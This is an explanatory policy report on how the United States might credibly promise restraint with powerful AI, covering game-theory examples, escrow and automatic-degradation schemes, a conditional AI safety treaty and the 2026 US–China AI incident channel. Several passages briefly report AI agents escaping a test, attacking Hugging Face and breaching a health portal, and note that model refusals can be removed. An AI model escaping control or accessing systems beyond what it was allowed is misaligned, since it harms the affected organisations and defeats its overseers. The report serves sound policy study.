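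Suppose states A and B share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and A will become dominant after the first year. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, but the war destroys a fifth of the benefits. Each state can therefore expect 0.5 × 10 × 80, or 400, from war. Splitting everything equally would give each 500. But once A is dominant, it can leave B with only 5 a year. Even if A gave up its whole share in the first year, B would get just 100 + 9 × 5, or 145, so B fights. If A still had to leave B with 35 a year once dominant, B could get as much as 415 by waiting, and the two could settle.

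Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A frontier AI project is similar, because a rival that lets it continue may be in a weaker position at the next negotiation.

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial after AI had made its economy many times larger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Other governments could threaten to cut off trade, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need to trade with them.

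Their second difficulty, the "type shift" problem, is that leaders or their aims may change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will eventually leave office, and might grow more ambitious before then as domination became easier. Past conduct is limited evidence of what a leader would do, since no official has ever held that much power. Delaney suggests that AI might improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. That would help with doubts about the leaders who sign it, but not about their successors.

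### Four ways to make a promise costly

A state can make its word more believable by attaching a cost to it. The cost may reveal what the state wants, or change what it will want to do later. Patell and Guest use four categories from research on international relations:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly pledges that the country will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking the pledge |
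| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government funds a large research programme on making models refuse to help with such attacks |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to paying for permanent monitoring of its military models |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The government deposits valuable assets with a third party and loses them if it attacks |

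They test all four in a simple game. State A, the leader, is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival B does not know which. A chooses how large a cost to take on, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B holds back, A gets a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose each side would lose 40 in a war. An aggressive A would gain 100 by trampling B, minus any penalty, while a restrained A would gain nothing. B would lose 200 if trampled. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

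In the tying-hands version, A incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive A gains 100 by breaking it, so a penalty of 60 still leaves it 40 ahead and wouldn't restrain the leaders B fears most. Both types of A will keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which here means at least 100. If AI raised that gain to 1,000, a penalty fixed at 100 would still leave an aggressive A 900 ahead. If the gain stayed at 100 but an aggressive A thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to be 200.

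B learns nothing about A's intentions from such a pledge, because both types of A make it. The pledge works only by making an attack unprofitable. It could reveal A's type if an aggressive A would rather fight now than accept the limit. For that, the penalty must be at least 140, which is the gain plus the cost of war, and an aggressive A must expect to lose at least 40 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up.

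Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments can punish a state only if it still needs something from them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being rich and admired to ruling the world as a tyrant, but that it probably wouldn't be enough by itself to make a pledge credible.

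Sunk costs are even less effective. In the example, a restrained A would give up as much as 40 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 140, because avoiding the war would also let it trample B. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Many military threats work the opposite way, because a state that cares more about a dispute will give up more to show it.

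Reducible costs work like penalties, so the deposit in the example would also have to be at least 100. Their advantage is that they do not depend on anyone's disapproval.

Even a sincere pledge can fail because leaders change. Suppose B is sure that A's present leaders are restrained, but thinks the penalty is too small to stop aggressive successors. B would lose 40 in a war now and 200 later if such successors took power, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance of that change is 20 percent or less.

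### Removing the option altogether

A state could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that have them but refuse to use them even when their operators ask. If rivals were certain of the guarantee, neither the size of the temptation nor a change of leadership would matter.

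Developers do not yet know how to provide such a guarantee. Users still get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals. The government giving the guarantee would presumably have the weights.

A rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about are limited in this way and that there are no others. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. The limits might also have to cover far more than weapons work, because a model that only helps with general science could still contribute to inventions with military uses.

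The hardest problem may be that a limited model could help build an unlimited one, unless it also refused to work on any successor without the same limits. That rule would have to survive many generations of models. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, which conflicts with safety researchers' aim of letting people change an AI system's goals when something goes wrong. Somebody could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

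### Measures the United States could start now

The nearer-term measures are weaker, and Patell and Guest would combine several of them. Diplomacy is the easiest. A state can give private assurances without meaning them, so they prove little, but regular talks would let a rival notice if American aims were changing. Talks would also help American officials find out whether the rival believed their assurances. Otherwise, they might learn that it didn't only when it attacked.

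Developers could add a rule about respecting sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could then publish its procedure for changing such a rule, audit any removal, and limit who may use a model without the rule. Even a rule that officials could easily remove would be mild evidence of their intentions. But a specification is less reassuring if the government punishes developers for setting limits that obstruct it, and rivals will have noticed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

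Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty, though foreign governments may know little about them. The Defense Department could also loosen the secrecy around weapons that come out of AI research. For some of its most sensitive projects, which it protects through Special Access Programs, it may inform only a few senior members of Congress and their staff. It could end this limited disclosure for AI-derived weapons and promise to use them only in response to aggression. However, a rival might take new rules of this kind as a sign that such weapons were close. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns more generally that governments have many opportunities to misread one another's signals about AI.

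Limits on the president's power to start wars would be more substantial. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force first, reported it within 48 hours and relied on having 60 days to end it. In 2011, government lawyers argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to American air strikes on Libya because the strikes did not count as "hostilities". The executive branch was interpreting the trigger of a rule meant to bind it, as companies do with their own safety policies.

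A new law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter a great deal, because a definition like the one in a 2014 bill could miss an attack by autonomous weapons or hackers. That bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but such an attack might involve no soldiers in combat and be over in an hour. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president notify only eight congressional leaders or delay notice. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

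### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Three more speculative mechanisms would depend less on future leaders' goodwill. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, and are not sure it should.

**Escrow.** The United States would deposit money or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. One proposal is therefore to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise not to attack, so the deposit could be permanent. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

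The main weakness of this arrangement is that the United States could bribe, threaten or invade the host. A host that could destroy the chips quickly would be harder to defeat, because the United States would have to strike it and the rival at the same time. A rival could check this arrangement more easily than a promise about a model's behaviour, since inspectors can count chips. But inspectors would also need to know how many chips the United States had elsewhere, because losing a deposit it could easily replace would not be much of a penalty. If the host acted on a false report, it would destroy a very valuable asset belonging to a country that had kept its word. The host might also use its control of the chips to demand unrelated concessions.

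The deposit would have to keep its value as AI made other things cheaper. Chips in particular would lose value as they went out of date. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows or, more fancifully, including historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more abundant.

**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in the 1980s. An active shield would have to constrain the state that owns it. Existing locks on nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use by individuals, but the state can still open them.

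The owner could get around the locks by tampering with them, faking an attack on itself, or building ordinary weapons as well. A rival would need to inspect the locks and be confident that shields made up most of the arsenal, while the owner would worry that inspectors were learning how to jam the locks. If the locks stayed closed during a real attack, the owner would be defenceless, and if they opened by mistake, they could start a war. The two sides would also struggle to agree on the criteria for opening them, because each would favour tests that it secretly knew how to fool.

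A simpler lock could disable a missile when it entered a rival's airspace, which would only require tracking the missile's location. But this would also prevent the state from using the missile to retaliate, which is the main purpose of a nuclear deterrent. If the lock opened after an enemy attack, the weapon would again need a reliable way to detect one.

Under **automatic degradation**, evidence of an American first strike would trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal notified the UN Security Council of a serious violation, sanctions returned after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

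Leaders planning an attack would want to switch the mechanism off first, so it binds them only if they can't. But if nobody can switch it off, nobody can stop it after a false alarm. A rival would have to confirm that the mechanism controlled assets the United States needed, and that there were no spare data centres outside the system. The rival would also have an incentive to forge evidence of an American attack, since this would disable its opponent without any fighting. Locking the assets for a fixed period instead of destroying them would make an error less harmful, but it would also reduce the penalty for attacking.

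The earlier figures show how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the system has a 1 percent chance of triggering by mistake each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 9.6 percent, so the expected loss is 9.6. The United States would lose 40 in a war, so the system is worth having only if it lowers the chance of war by at least 24 percentage points. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of preventive war to be low, which would make such a system hard to justify. If the false-trigger rate were one in a thousand per year, the required reduction would fall to about 2.5 percentage points. Even this lower figure assumes that false triggers happen only by accident and that no enemy causes one deliberately.

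A cruder version may already exist. Patell and Guest point to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state that has gained lasting access to American infrastructure. China might be able to use such access to punish an American attack. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that being vulnerable to punishment can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. He adds that deliberately making American AI vulnerable would be hard, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

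### Objections, and why partial reassurance may be enough

Some Americans would see any such limit as an undue concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since a war with a near-equal would do it extreme harm even if it won. At times during the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. Their own version of the objection seems stronger, which is that once a country can bind itself, rivals may demand other, less reasonable promises. Patell and Guest leave open how to prevent this.

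They largely accept that restraint may be impossible to verify and too weak to withstand an enormous temptation. If a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, the available measures probably won't reassure it. But governments are likely to be less certain. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get there first, or that it would use the advantage to destroy anyone. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise of restraint needs to last only until then.

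In the example, B attacks only if it thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled. Delaney puts the chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50 percent. A reader who had looked into the question put it below 10 percent. If B believes the figure is 50 percent, it holds back as long as it thinks the United States is no more than 40 percent likely to use the advantage. If B believes the figure is 10 percent, it holds back even if it is sure that the United States would use the advantage. American officials could therefore prevent an attack by lowering a rival's estimate of how likely the United States is to use the advantage from 60 percent to 40, without having to prove that their country is harmless.

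This is the best argument for restraint, but it works better against war than against sabotage. Suppose B would lose only 4 by hacking an American data centre, instead of the 40 it would lose by going to war, and the hack worked just as well. B would then hack whenever it put the risk of being trampled above 2 percent. Modest reassurance might therefore prevent missile strikes but have little effect on hacking.

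The United States could keep a promise not to trample other countries and still sabotage Chinese data centres to protect its lead, as long as it did not threaten China's survival. This gap matters if Burdette and Demelash are right that the leader is more likely to attack. To close it, Mazarr proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to use its new capabilities sparingly and to work with China on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support for working together on shared dangers. It suggests that adding shared risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI, to a game model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

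Mazarr does not think the two countries trust each other enough for promises to work alone, so he puts more weight on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller go further. They would make the American AI industry hard to disable and prepare to counter whatever a rival's AI made possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country can do this without anyone else's trust, but it cannot fully combine resilience with the strongest forms of restraint. Chips in escrow reassure a rival only if losing them would hurt the United States, and a resilient industry could absorb that loss.

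## A conditional treaty and the US–China incident channel

The United States and China could also agree in advance how both will respond to dangerous AI. In 2024 a nonprofit proposed a treaty under which both countries would halt dangerous training. In September 2026 the two governments took the much smaller step of agreeing to a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

### A treaty that would halt training

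In November 2024, TIME published a proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) contains the full text and replies to early critics.

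The idea builds on a policy paper in Science earlier that year, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended if-then commitments that take effect when testers find "red-line" capabilities in frontier models. They wanted companies to make these commitments while governments were still working on regulation. Under the treaty, states would make the commitments instead, and finding a red-line capability would trigger a halt. Because the treaty would cover every developer in the signatory countries, a careful company would not fall behind a careless one by complying.

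Models built for a single task, such as finding new medicines, could continue. A more general model could also continue if its developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which Otto gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

That number is too lenient, and compliance with it is too hard to prove. A reactor accident kills a limited number of people, whereas the treaty is meant to prevent human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.002 percent annual chance of extinction means 160,000 expected deaths a year for each model. Fifty such models with independent risks would together carry a risk of about 1 percent over a decade. A developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a model met the standard. In practice, the developer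 would have to rely on a safety case, and OpenAI's experience in September 2026 showed how one false assumption can invalidate a safety case.

The treaty leaves the most important question, how close is too close, to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, China and other countries have set up. These institutes know how to test models and are independent of the companies. One critic objected that the article promised a solution but left its crucial part to the institutes. Otto replied that the article was meant to outline a solution for others to fill in, and changed the title of the forum post. That is a fair answer for a short article, but governments could sign such a treaty while disagreeing about when it would apply. In 2024 Otto considered all existing AI far below the danger level. Some institutes might have disagreed after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and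 attacked Hugging Face.

The institutes are also less independent of their governments than of the companies. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and a government that can change an institute's mission can influence its findings.

The treaty's effect would depend heavily on its voting rule. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each recognise 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly judge 10 percent of safe ones to be dangerous, and that their errors are independent. If either institute could order a halt, the treaty would stop 96 percent of dangerous models and 19 percent of safe ones. If both had to agree, it would stop 64 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of safe ones. These figures assume honest judgments, but the first rule would let the country that was behind stop the leader, and the second would let each country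 protect its own companies.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar choice. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council was to lift its sanctions in return. Reimposing them would normally take a new resolution, which any of the Council's five permanent members could veto. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto it if Iran cheated.

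The "snapback" described earlier reversed this default. Once a party gave notice of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and a permanent member could veto that resolution too. Britain, France or the United States could therefore act alone to restore the sanctions, and no other member could veto their return.

Everything after the notification was automatic, but giving notice was a political decision, and states could dispute who was entitled to give it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members held that the United States was no longer a party, and they ignored the attempt.

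Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They later concluded that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

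The default worked as its designers intended, but the results were disappointing. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and refused to recognise it. In November Iran ended an inspection agreement it had reached with the International Atomic Energy Agency two months earlier. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The snapback was probably not the main cause, since both countries had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But it did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

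The snapback power would have expired on 18 October 2025. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but the Europeans acted only when they were about to lose the option. A penalty that can only be imposed in full is hard to use for a small violation, and an expiry date gives the holder a reason to use the penalty before it lapses.

An AI treaty could copy the reversed default, so that a halt would begin after a fixed period unless the parties agreed to let training continue. This would prevent the leading country from blocking a halt, but it would also let its rival start one without good evidence. The period would have to be short, because at the four-week pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, a developer could finish another generation of models during a 30-day notice period.

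Enforcing a training halt would be harder than enforcing sanctions on Iran. Other countries can refuse to trade with a state that rejects the sanctions against it, but a training halt works only if each government stops training in its own data centres. A government that considered the trigger illegitimate could let training continue, as Russia and China let trade with Iran continue.

### Agreeing how a pause would end

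The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives more detail on starting a halt than on ending one. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the US and China would agree on both in advance. Red lines would define when a pause starts, and green lines would specify the control methods the countries needed to see before winding it down. They would first build the means to monitor each other's data centres, which the supporter of a pause expects to be less intrusive than nuclear inspections. People could keep using existing models during the pause. Even a preliminary framework might help, because the governments could adopt it quickly after an alarming incident.

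David Krueger, a speaker at protests for an AI pause, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Nobody would have to stop alone, although the antitrust problems described earlier would affect the first step.

Plan A in *AI 2040* also proposes an agreed pause and describes ways it could fail. Even critics who would like a pause doubt that governments could arrange one in time if superintelligence may arrive by 2030. They also worry that a sudden stop could crash the American economy because so much of it depends on further progress in AI, and this risk gives politicians a strong reason to refuse. As chips improve and spread, more organisations become able to train a dangerous model. Two leading companies are much easier to monitor than a dozen in several countries, so a pause that broke down after some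 years might leave the world worse off than no pause.

The spread of chips is a good reason to monitor computing power as well as the leading companies. Critics also expect progress to surge when a pause ends, because researchers will have kept working in private and hardware will have kept improving. At the baseline rate in Anthropic's example, the first full-sized run after a two-year halt in training could be an 81-fold jump. The terms for ending a pause would therefore have to limit the size of the next step as well as require better safeguards. Under a rule like Anthropic's first policy, with tests after every fourfold increase, developers would need four steps to reach the full 81-fold increase.

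### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Neither government has endorsed a halt. After the September summit in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably made agreement easier, since China could accept the alert system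 without appearing to accept the controls.

China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the countries' first dialogue on AI within their existing trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The White House published the summit's results on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports two commitments from its fact sheet, using the name that Trump prefers for AI:

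- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

China's foreign ministry also announced a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents. It said separately that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Neither government defined an incident or listed what a notification should contain. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not say whether the channel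 was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the United States and China had confirmed a dialogue for 27 November. By 5 December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place, and neither government had announced an incident threshold or an opening date for the channel. Officials may be working out the details in private, so the delay may mean little, but so far the two governments have only promised to create a trigger.

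### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, a much broader rule.

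VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version was in a written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The evidence for a shared military rule therefore comes from the American side.

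In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put it in a statement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less well documented.

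Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether one person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. The answer could determine whether the rule changes anything, because an officer who approves an operation in the morning may have no say over what the software attacks that afternoon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

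The understanding could still be useful alongside the channel, because a warning that an attack was accidental helps only if someone on the other side can read it and call off the response.

### Which incidents to report

Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

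Triolo's threshold would produce more reports than Chan's. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, even though nobody in China was a victim, whereas Chan's probably would not. Neither would clearly cover the breach of an Australian government health portal by an OpenAI agent, because the damage was in a third country and apparently not severe. But a government worried about losing control of AI would want to hear about an escape wherever the agent ended up. A threshold based on conduct gives earlier warning, while one based on harm is easier to apply and less likely to overwhelm officials with minor reports.

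Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She proposes that warnings about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure reach both leaders quickly. This suggests that the two countries could use several thresholds, with technical staff exchanging reports of minor escapes and senior officials seeing only the dangerous ones.

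Governments can report only the incidents they know about. Triolo said that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that technical staff would have to run the channel, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. The United States has state reporting laws but lacks much of what he describes. If Washington promised to warn Beijing within a day, American companies would have to report to Washington within hours, rather than the 15 days California allows.

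A reporting law alone would not have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. The two governments should therefore also be able to use the channel to ask each other questions. A Chinese company under attack by an unidentified AI agent could ask its government to find out whether the agent was American, and the answer might lead an American developer to stop it.

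### When a report calms a crisis, and when it fails

Under the halt treaty, admitting to a loss of control could stop a country's most valuable AI work, so a government would have a strong incentive to describe the incident as minor or keep it secret. A threat of sabotage creates an even stronger incentive, since an enemy might learn from the report what to attack. A government risks much less by reporting an incident when the only consequence is a conversation. The report also lets the other side prepare, for example by disconnecting vulnerable systems, without having to decide whether anyone deserves punishment.

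A message can also change what the other side believes. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital network, and China will retaliate if it thinks the chance that the attack was deliberate is above 25 percent. The United States promptly reports 80 percent of accidents. After a deliberate attack, it falsely reports an accident 20 percent of the time. If China knows these rates, its estimate changes as follows:

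| China's first estimate that the attack was deliberate | After an accident report | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% |

In the first row, China would retaliate without a channel, and a report prevents this. In the second row, China would not retaliate without a channel, but with one, China retaliates when no report arrives. One accident in five goes unreported, perhaps because the developer has not noticed it, and China mistakes each of those for an attack. A channel that usually works can therefore make silence more dangerous, so each side would need to know how often the other's companies miss incidents. They could also agree to ask before drawing conclusions from silence.

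Silence may also be deliberate. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk because it wants to show anger, or because nobody available has permission to answer. Giving technical staff standing authority to send and confirm reports would help with the lack of permission.

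False reports weaken the channel more gradually. In the first row, an accident report still prevents retaliation if the United States lies after at most about 62 percent of deliberate attacks. Above that rate, China would ignore the message. A government could also send a false warning to make its rival shut down a useful system, or ask about an invented incident to learn how the rival monitors its models. Logs or samples of the agent's code would make an honest report easier to believe.

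Such evidence may reveal secrets. An account of how an agent escaped could expose an unknown software flaw, the abilities of an unreleased model or the methods the developer used to catch it. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Trump's reluctance to share American technology makes such protection especially important.

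The two countries could send each report in stages. The first message might give only the time, the kind of system affected, whether the agent was still active and whether anyone had intended the attack. This would be enough for the recipient to protect its networks and perhaps delay retaliation. Technical evidence could follow once the developer had fixed the flaw, though a recipient that suspected a deliberate attack might not wait that long.
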